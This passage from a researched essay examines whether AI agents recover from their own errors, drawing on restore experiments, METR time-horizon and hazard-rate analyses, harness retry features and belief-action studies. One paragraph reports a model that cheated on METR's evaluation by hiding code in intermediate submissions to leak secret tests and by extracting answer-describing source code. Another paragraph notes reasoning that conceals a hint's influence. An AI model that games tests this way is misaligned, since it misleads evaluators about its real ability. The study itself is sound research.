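| Version | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9 |
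| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2 |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9 |

Restoring the agent's context but not the files was worse than restoring neither. The agent's history then omitted its later actions, although the files still reflected them. This fits Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that a clean record does harm when the environment still contains the error.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and restarted each from the same point twice, once by carrying on and once with AgentRewind. Both times, the prompt mentioned the repeated failure and asked for a different approach. Carrying on rescued 8% of the runs, and AgentRewind rescued 30%. The recovery formula assumes that an agent repairs an error before the error does harm, and these runs suggest how much harder repair becomes afterwards. AgentRewind cannot undo effects outside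 its working files, such as a sent email, and it relies on outside checks to detect that a run has stalled.

An agent may also wrongly record a step as complete and then build on it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts each part of a task with a fresh context and has a separate copy of the model inspect the actual files and programs before the next part begins. On WeaveBench, a set of long computer tasks, this raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's success rate from 51.8% to 80.7%. The same model filled every role, so the gain did not come from a stronger model doing the checking.

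### Why self-conditioning counts against control

A constant error rate is compatible with control, as Shepherd's basketball player shows. Self-conditioning is worse because a mistake makes further mistakes more likely. This is positive feedback, whereas control by negative feedback requires a deviation to produce a correction.

If one agent makes an error on 1% of its steps throughout, and another starts at 1% but its error rate rises by one percentage point with every error, then over 200 steps the first will make two errors on average and the second more than six. Both have the same chance of making no errors, because their error rates are the same until the first error. They differ only in what happens after an error, which is where, on Frankfurt's account, we should look for evidence of guidance.

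Sinha and colleagues' models became worse at adding the next number, even though the dictionary was still in the context and each new step was no harder than before. If nobody told the models that the earlier totals were wrong or gave them a chance to check, that would excuse their failure to repair those totals, but it would not explain this decline.

Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. Agents may learn from a recovery during a run, or the errors that recur may be the easy ones to fix. Both explanations are compatible with self-conditioning, which concerns how often an agent makes errors, not how often it repairs them, and an agent that makes the same type of error again has not learned to avoid it.

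### Whether thinking models escape

On the running-total task, Qwen3's thinking models showed no positive feedback, since their accuracy did not depend on how many earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier totals, so the models presumably recalculated each total from the words and the dictionary. Recalculating protects a model from its past errors, but it is not the same as noticing an error and compensating for it. It also works only when the model can easily redo everything from information that is still correct, so it would not help an agent that has overwritten six image files.

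Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from producing likely continuations toward producing correct answers, or earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the harness removed their old reasoning from the history. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step and kept that reasoning in the context still showed self-conditioning. If removing the reasoning explains the difference, the result may not apply to agents such as Codex, whose harness sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every request.

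An agent in control of a long task should also check more carefully after it finds a mistake, because negative feedback requires more than a level error rate. There is some sign of this within a single chain of thought, since the models tested by von Recum and colleagues sometimes reasoned for much longer after a planted false statement. The evidence is weaker when the mistake is outside the model's reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not clearly benefit from a warning that a saved value was wrong, although they could have used their tools to look for the right one.

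## What success rates on long tasks reveal about recovery

Experiments with planted errors show what a model does after a mistake, but many of them use artificial tasks. Researchers have also tried to study recovery by looking at how often agents finish realistic software tasks of different lengths. An agent that never recovers must avoid every serious error to finish a task, so we might expect its success rate to fall more steeply with task length than that of an agent that recovers well. Nearly all the data for this argument come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

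### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which works like this:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The average of their successful times becomes the task's length. If nobody has a successful time, a researcher estimates one.
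2. An agent attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR marks each run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rates and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The fitted curve has the form:

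probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ]

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller *β* makes the curve shallower and widens the gap between the two horizons.

Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and estimated that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success and a little over an hour for 80%. These figures are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. The test set had only 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human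 times for only 5 of them. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

In November 2026, METR published an updated evaluation in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did less well when the work called for judgement. When they designed new evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

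A horizon is also specific to a kind of task, much as control in Shepherd's sense is specific to a set of circumstances. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee is only about two minutes.

Agents sometimes succeed by methods that nobody permitted, and tests are not meant to count those successes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

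### From repeating to giving up

Success rates do not show how an agent fails, so Kwa and colleagues also read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by the reasoning model o1.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
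| Other | 1 | 1 |

They concluded that newer models adapt to mistakes much better. The fall in repetition supports this, since an agent that repeats a failed action is not responding to what went wrong. But half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, so it often stopped repeating itself without finding another way. The two columns also aren't directly comparable, because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so the tasks it failed were harder and gave it more reason to give up.

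The records are also consistent with fault-injection findings on silent failures. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information themselves.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline in success on longer tasks. Ord's idea uses the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If this rate is the same for every minute of human working time, success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

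probability of success = 0.5 raised to the power (*t* ÷ *h*)

An agent with a one-hour half-life would finish half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The arithmetic is the same as multiplying the success rates of independent steps, with each minute of human work treated as a step. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

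Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The first inference is reasonable, but the second does not follow. Suppose one agent makes errors on 1% of its steps and repairs none, while another makes errors on 10% and repairs nine out of ten. Both leave an unrepaired error on 1% of steps, so they have the same constant hazard rate and the same half-life, even though only the second corrects itself. A constant rate would show only that whatever recovery there is does not become more or less effective as the task goes on.

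Ord also noticed that human success rates do not seem to have a constant half-life. About half of human attempts succeeded on 90-minute tasks, and more than a fifth succeeded on 12-hour tasks. If the hazard rate were constant, the 12-hour figure would be below 1%. Ord gives it as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours, so the difference is greater than the essay suggests. One possible reason is that people are better at correcting failed subtasks. Another is that the human curve combines people of different ability, and the more able ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

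*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR usually reports horizons at fixed success rates instead of comparing agents with the people who attempted the same tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' study, only 286 of the 558 timed human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If skilled professionals fail about half the time, an agent's failure on one of these tasks is weak evidence that it lacks guidance.

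### Hazard rates that seem to decline

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape *c*:

probability of success = 0.5 raised to the power (*t* ÷ *h*)ᶜ

When *c* is 1, this is Ord's half-life. The hazard rate declines as the task goes on if the shape is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and a shape of about 0.37 for people. Hamilton interpreted these results to mean that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go, and that people are even better at correcting errors.

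In February 2026, Ord accepted the main finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant rate, because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, a constant rate predicts 93% success on 12-minute tasks and 6% on eight-hour tasks, while a shape of 0.6 predicts 84% and 20%. Better models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but Ord pointed out that the shape had changed little as models improved over the years, so the rates declined in much the same way.

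This looks encouraging for recovery, since agents would seem to become less likely to fail once they have got through the early part of a task. But Hamilton warned that task length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data, and that the Weibull curve fits no better overall than METR's own, as each curve was the better fit for seven models.

A few failures on easy tasks can also change the shape of the fitted curve. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The curve no longer had to be shallow to fit failures on very short tasks, so it dropped more steeply on longer ones.

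The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. An agent's success rate should therefore hardly fall over this range, and its hazard rate, measured against human time, would appear to drop almost to zero whether or not the agent recovered from any errors.

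### Why the average can mislead

A deeper problem with inferring recovery from these curves is that the success rates for one hour and four hours come from different tasks. The curves therefore don't show how an agent's risk of failure changes between the first hour of a task and the fourth. To read a curve as the history of a single run, we have to assume that tasks of every length are otherwise alike.

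Suppose instead that tasks come in two kinds, equally common at every length. In each hour of human work, the agent has a 10% chance of failing on a steady task, such as converting a long series of similar files, and a 50% chance on a treacherous one, such as tracing an intermittent fault. Both rates stay constant.

| Task length | Success on steady tasks (%) | Success on treacherous tasks (%) | Average success (%) | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour (%) |
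|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 30 |
| 2 hours | 81.0 | 25.0 | 53.0 | 24 |
| 3 hours | 72.9 | 12.5 | 42.7 | 19 |
| 4 hours | 65.6 | 6.3 | 35.9 | 16 |

The last column falls from 30% to 16%, although the agent never becomes safer on either kind of task. Treacherous tasks account for more than a third of its successes at one hour but fewer than a tenth by four hours, so the average increasingly reflects the steady tasks. Demographers have known for decades of this effect, in which the frailest members of a population die first and leave a hardier group behind. Ord raised the possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

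Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever *β* in METR's formula is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates produces exactly the same curve as the formula. Tasks whose hazard rates all rise can also produce it, and if *β* is below 1, so can tasks whose rates all decline. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these possibilities, because they produce identical curves.

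A model falls in this range if its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's is well under a quarter, so its curve is compatible with all three possibilities. Hamilton's shapes are ambiguous in the same way. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates but varied difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the average. The fitted shape was 0.53, which would ordinarily suggest a rapidly declining hazard rate.

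### What a second run adds

Running each task twice provides information that the curve lacks. For the one-hour tasks in the example, both runs succeed 81% of the time on the steady tasks and 25% of the time on the treacherous ones, for an average of 53%. A single run on two-hour tasks has the same average success rate. For any mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task.

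If an agent's risk of failure rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the agent is more likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task than on one run of a two-hour task. Researchers can estimate whether risk rises or falls by finding the task length at which one success is as likely as two successes on the one-hour task. That length is under two hours if risk rises and over two hours if it falls.

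Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks, with most tasks appearing in both. Zhao found no evidence that hazard rates decline within tasks for any model. For the typical leading model, two successes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one success on a task of 79 minutes in the older release and 86 minutes in the newer one. Both lengths are well short of the two hours expected under a constant hazard rate, which suggests that the rate rises. The table gives the number of leading models whose entire 95% confidence interval indicated a rise.

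| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row is the main reason for caution. In the newer release, the result disappears when the analysis excludes tasks whose length a researcher estimated, and Zhao has not established why. This matters because most of the very long tasks have estimated lengths.

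The method also depends on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, apart from sharing that task's difficulty. If a server fault spoiled several runs launched together, their results would match for a reason unrelated to the agent, so Zhao separately compared runs that started in different batches. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, which would be false if the designers of long tasks tended to choose harder subjects. METR must not have rerun or excluded tasks in a way that depended on their results. The success curve must also have roughly the shape that METR assumes.

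Even if all of this holds, we can read the result as a change within a task only if we assume that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. A one-hour repair to a small program may be nothing like the first hour of writing a large one. Without that assumption, the data could mean only that difficulty for agents rises faster than the time the tasks take people.

If the hazard rate did rise within tasks, that would fit the controlled evidence of self-conditioning, where a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely. It would also fit tasks whose last stages are the hardest. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors along the way. This would separate the effects of self-conditioning and recovery from those of difficulty, which is not possible with METR's existing data.

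### Two ways to succeed 80% of the time

Repeated runs also give more direct evidence about control. Engineers measure how dependable an agent is with pass^k, the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all succeed. Two agents that both succeed in 80% of their runs can have different pass^k values. If one has an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 is about 41% (0.8⁴). If the other always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest, its pass^4 is 80%.

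Shepherd's success rate over all runs is 0.8 for both agents, and they differ only in their results on individual tasks. The first agent is evidently able to do every task, but in a fifth of its runs something goes wrong that it does not correct. The second seems to have more control over the tasks it can do, because nothing that varies from run to run makes it fail them. Its failures on the other tasks are also easier to excuse, since it may lack knowledge that those tasks require.

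But a program that looked up stored answers would have no guidance at all, and it would behave like the second agent, always succeeding on tasks in its store and always failing on others. The first agent might be guiding its actions competently in tasks that involve some luck, as when a good basketball player misses a free throw. It also gains more from repeated attempts, provided something outside the agent can recognise a success. It succeeds at least once in four attempts 99.8% of the time, while the second agent gains nothing from trying again. The second pattern is therefore better evidence of control only if the agent still succeeds dependably when the tasks are changed.

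Real agents fall between the two, and on METR's tasks they seem closer to the second. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, four runs would all succeed on about 35% of the tasks in this range. For an agent with a 50% chance on every task, four runs would all succeed on only about 6%.

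Larger analyses of METR's data support the same conclusion. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites an October 2026 study by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the ordinary 50% horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. It would be four times as long if hazard rates were constant, and the two lengths would be equal if agents solved each task either every time or never.

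This agreement counts against the simplest version of Ord's account, in which every task of the same length carries the same risk of a random failure. GPT-5 would then have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon, and six runs would all agree on only about 3% of such tasks, not two thirds. The outcome must depend mostly on something about the task, such as whether it requires a technique the model has not learned, and less on accidents during the run.

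An agent that succeeds on every run of a task may be good at recovery. Runs of the same task rarely go the same way step by step, so the agent may be making different small errors each time and correcting them. It may also be making no errors. METR scores only the finished work, so its results don't show which is true. Tasks with mixed results are the most useful of the three groups for studying recovery, since the agent has shown that it can do them but still sometimes fails. Researchers could compare the successful and failed runs of each task and look for the step where they diverged.

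Repeated runs of an identical task differ almost only by chance, so an agent could get a perfect pass^k by following a rigid routine. To test for this, researchers could take a long task that an agent always completes, change a file name, a date format or the order of the steps, and check whether the agent still completes the task every time.

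## Whether the recovery belongs to the model or to the software around it

Even an agent that completed every altered version of a long task might have succeeded because of its harness. Suppose the shop manager's refunds tool fails, but the manager still receives the right net figure. A rule in the harness may have repeated the call until an overloaded server responded. Or the tool may have shut down permanently, and the harness may have included a suggestion to use the company's monthly summary of refunds in the model's input. Or the model may have received only the error and identified the summary as a substitute on its own.

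### Retry features in current agent software

Developers can already add automatic retries and automatic advice to an agent. Temporal is a program that runs long jobs and restarts the steps that fail. Its *Google ADK*, a guide to using Temporal with Google's Agent Development Kit, tells developers to turn off the retries built into the software that contacts the model, so that only Temporal's retry policy applies. When a call to the model fails, the model has not yet produced anything, so this kind of recovery cannot be the model's. Woo and colleagues mention a component of LangChain, another toolkit for building agents, that retries failed tool calls.

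Strands Agents' *Goal Loop* describes a feature that reruns a whole agent until its work passes a check. The check can be a program or a second agent that judges the work against a goal written in ordinary language. In one example, the check runs a set of tests and, if they fail, returns "Tests failed" and the last 4,000 characters of the output as feedback for the next attempt. By default, the number of attempts is unlimited. The agent's apparent persistence comes from the harness, because the model would otherwise have stopped after its first attempt.

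Some software only advises the model, which still has to act on the advice. Google ADK's *Reflect and Retry* describes a plugin that intercepts a failed tool call, gives the model guidance on correcting it, and retries up to a set limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers add text to the context after a failure. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues looked for controlled evaluations of such features and found none.

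Woo and colleagues built a similar feature into the engine, the program that runs the model. It detects a failed tool result and adds an advisory note of the kind they had tested in controlled studies. The note appears only in the text the model reads for that step, not in the history the harness keeps. A developer reading that history would see an error followed by a sensible response, with no sign of the advice. The engine does record each intervention in a separate log.

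In the remaining case, the model finds the correction itself. *Failure makes the agent stronger* describes training meant to teach a model to diagnose a failed call from the evidence of the previous step and then write a corrected call that will run. People chose to reward this behaviour, but after training it no longer depends on a rule or a note in the harness.

### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between these cases the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind from body, although it makes no claim about minds. It describes today's agents as a learned model joined to a harness that holds the rules for memory, permissions, retries and stopping. It calls control exogenous when it is outside the model and endogenous when the model has learned it.

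The model and the software around it exchange only text. In a nervous system, fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep the body upright while slower ones choose between actions, and these circuits influence one another continuously without putting anything into words. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that the narrow channel in artificial agents makes them sensitive to details of the software. A model can seem incapable of something merely because the software around it is badly designed.

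The software around the model made a large difference in Woo and colleagues' tests. With no faults injected, Llama 3.3 70B passed 82% of its ToolMaze runs in one program for running models and 24% in another. The programs differed in how they formatted conversations and parsed the model's tool calls. Anyone who tested the model only in the second program would have badly underestimated it.

Control over recovery can also move from the harness to the model over time. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool calls, and a model trained this way can learn retry and stopping rules that used to be in the harness. One version of a product might therefore repeat a failed call because of a rule in the harness, and the next version because of its model's training, even though their logs look the same. The division between model and harness can remain,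 because it concerns how an agent runs and not how its model learned. The harness can still end a run at any moment, even if the model recovers very well from errors.

### Treating model and harness as one agent

One reply is that the question is mistaken because the candidate for agency is the whole system. When a person catches a falling cup, we don't ask whether the person or their cerebellum caught it. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this reply its best support in an essay for a contest on AI risk. They describe language agents that store their beliefs, desires, plans and observations as sentences in files. The surrounding program determines what each kind of sentence does. It gives the model the relevant beliefs and desires, prompts it for a plan, and uses the plan to guide what happens next.

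Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading other residents to vote for him. Each agent stores its experiences, draws general conclusions from them, plans its day, and revises the plan when something unexpected happens. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such behaviour can be predicted from the agent's beliefs and desires, as a person's can. The language model's calculations are hard to interpret, but so is the neural activity behind a human plan.

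On this account, a state is a belief or a plan if it functions as one, and in a language agent the model and the program perform that function together. If a tool fails, and the agent records the failure among its beliefs and changes its plan in response, the correction belongs to the whole system. The account also suggests how a plan could meet Shepherd's condition of belonging to the agent as a whole, which is hard to apply to a model alone.

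However, a sentence that is called a belief may not function as one. When Zhao and colleagues replaced agents' stored lessons with meaningless symbols, performance on most tasks hardly changed, so those lessons were not functioning as beliefs. Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent's files have the roles that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe. A good experiment would change a stored belief about a failed tool and check whether the plan changes to match.

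Their essay also assumes that nobody tells the model its outputs are driving an agent. In current agents, the model usually has this information, because its context describes the tools and how to use them. Much of the planning now happens in the model's own reasoning instead of in separate files, so the program contributes less than it did in Smallville. According to HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?*, Goldstein is unsure whether today's systems have beliefs and desires of their own.

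Counting the harness as part of the agent does not settle whether the agent guides what the harness does. In Frankfurt's example, a person's pupils widen without the person guiding them. An automatic retry could likewise happen within the combined system without the system guiding it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the example of a nurse whose work serves a patient's needs even though the patient is not acting. A harness that repairs every call might similarly serve the agent's goal without the agent having done anything.

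The Strands loop better supports crediting the whole system with the recovery. Its check compares the work with a goal and sends the model back to make changes if the work falls short. The loop needs both the check and the model to detect a deviation and compensate for it. A fixed rule that repeats every failed call is a weaker case, because it would repeat payments and requests for information alike, regardless of what the agent was trying to achieve.

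Saying that the harness belongs to the agent becomes less informative as more things are counted as part of the system. If the harness belongs, then perhaps so do the monitors that raise recovery rates and the programmer who listed the existing notes in an error message. Then "the system recovered" means little more than that somebody or something fixed the problem. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, offer a way to limit what counts. They hold that a system solves its own problems, rather than having them solved by chance or outside manipulation, partly because it keeps adjusting when results differ from what it expected.

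Researchers could apply this by swapping the model or the harness. If an agent recovers equally well with a much weaker model, the harness probably produced the recovery. If it recovers equally well under several different harnesses, the model probably did. Where recovery depends on a particular pairing of model and harness, as Llama 3.3 70B's success on ordinary tasks did, the credit belongs to the combination.

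### What the model knows and what it does

Suppose the model writes "I lack permission to read refunds, so I will use the monthly summary" and then calls the summary tool. The sentence might have caused the call or merely accompanied it, even though the recovery looks like the model's own. If a process that the sentence does not describe had already determined the choice, the sentence would be poor evidence that the model was acting on a plan.

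Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a nine-by-nine grid maze. The model has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Its input at each step is a text map of the whole maze and a note of whether it holds the key, with no record of its earlier moves. It reasons in writing and then moves left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model.

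They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, small programs that learn to read facts, such as the agent's position, from the model's internal activity. They inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated the belief-action gap:

gap = expected value of the best move, given the estimated belief − expected value of the move the model chose

Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is at a spot where moving up is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it is at a spot where the values are reversed. Moving up has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.6. If the model knew its position for certain, it could always choose the move worth 1, which would add another 0.2. The total expected loss from moving left is the sum, 0.8.

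| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its estimated beliefs more closely, although the beliefs themselves had become vaguer. The probes placed the agent in exactly the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% of the time after. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model use information more than it helped the model work out where it was.

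These figures depend on rough estimates. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of moves in new positions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so part of the change in the gap could come from the estimates.

Okcu and colleagues also give three examples that don't depend on these estimates. In each, the model moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. But a model can evidently have the fact it needs and still act against it, so correctly stating a problem is not enough to show that the model will respond to it.

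### Whether the written reasoning causes the action

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% early in the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. In the typical decision, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. The researchers could locate a stated choice in the text for 753 decisions. In nearly all of these, the preference had settled before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier.

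The announcement therefore usually came after the preference. Changes of preference were also rarely accompanied by changes in what the model reported about the maze. At least one of six reported facts switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of the 682 cases where the preferred move changed. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct.

The interventions are evidence that the reasoning affects the choice, although these observations might suggest that it only comments on a choice made elsewhere. When the researchers gave the model the map for one decision and the opening of its reasoning from another, the average probability was 60% to 67% for the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning and 13% to 17% for the move that belonged to the actual map. This held even when they borrowed only the first tenth of the reasoning.

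They also added a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, which often changed even a choice that had looked settled. When the move the model would eventually have made had a probability below 70%, it always switched to the second choice. When the probability was at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

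Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random pattern of the same size did. Replacing the model's entire internal state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another decision redirected 20.8% of choices. Okcu and colleagues warn that other edits might work better, and Tsui did raise a model's rate of correction by changing its internal activity, so the failed edits do not show that the model does not use the internal information.

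The results show that written reasoning can drive what this model does. They are weaker evidence of control, because a model that follows reasoning taken from another position is ignoring its current map. The added sentence named a move without giving a reason for it, so its effect does not show that the model responds to a diagnosis.

Woo and colleagues' notes provide a further test, using failed tools instead of a maze. They ran agents on ToolMaze with and without the notes, using the same model and the same program to run it. The notes raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3 8B's success on transient errors rose from 3% to 43%. Success rose even though the rules gave correct advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors, wrong advice for 3.9%, and no advice for the rest.

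Text placed before a decision can therefore change how an agent responds to a failed tool, as well as which way it moves in a maze. But here the harness wrote the text, which included the recommended action. The notes had no measurable effect on Kraishan's longer tasks, where one better decision may not change the final result. Chen and colleagues' experiments on role labels are another reason for caution, because the same words can have different effects when they appear to come from the model itself.

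A model's stated reasons can also leave out what influenced its answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who put hints in prompts, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably (B). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote reasoning in favour of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4. Even if a model does omit the hint, the hint may shape the written reasoning, which may still help cause the answer.

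The most useful experiment on error recovery would be to edit only the agent's diagnosis. After a refusal, researchers could change "I lack permission" to "the server is busy" in the model's reasoning, remove any stated plan, and let it continue. If the model then repeated the call, the diagnosis would be helping to cause the action. If it also detected that the edited diagnosis contradicted the error message, the evidence would be even better.

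### Learning from the effects of one's outputs

Another argument for agency is based on how a system learned to act. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which teaches a system to match given answers, are not. An image classifier learns to label pictures correctly, and its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. A system learning to play a video game must account for how each move changes what it will face later. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it has learned to choose its outputs through a process that is sensitive to these later effects and promotes success over a whole episode.

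One method that Butlin describes, Q-learning, shows how this works. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward that each action will bring. After an action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = immediate reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action) − current estimate

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent counts the rows in a sales table before adding them up. Counting earns no immediate reward, but it leads to a state whose best next action has an estimated value of 1. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for counting is 0.2, the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the estimate rises and the system learns to check because checking leads to later success. Butlin also accepts simpler methods that average the total reward following each action. These are closer to rewarding a language-model agent for a finished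 task.

A model trained only to predict the next word does not qualify as an agent, because its predictions during training do not affect the text it reads next. Training a model on its own tool calls and their results changes this, because its calls affect the results it then reads. Kumar and colleagues' method also comes close, since it rewards a second answer that the model writes after reading its first. Butlin thinks agency depends on the history that explains a model's outputs, so a deployed model can remain an agent after its weights stop changing, even if it cannot learn during a run.

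Recovery tests cannot directly establish how a model was trained. Butlin argues that a system trained only to imitate a reinforcement-learning agent would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically, so two models could handle every fault in ToolMaze the same way and only one of them be an agent. This dependence on past training makes Butlin's account hard to combine with Frankfurt's, which concerns what a system is ready to do now. Success on unfamiliar errors is still some evidence of the training Butlin's account requires, because systems trained on other systems' corrections often handle their own mistakes badly.

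Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons. An agent that predicts a double charge and checks whether a payment went through before repeating it would be a natural candidate, provided that the prediction influences its decision to check.

### Instability and lack of continuity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents are not agents in the normal sense, because they lack a stable identity. They describe four features of language models that undermine it: a model keeps no record between requests, it can give different outputs to the same prompt, small changes in wording can greatly alter its behaviour, and everything it receives or does has to pass through text.

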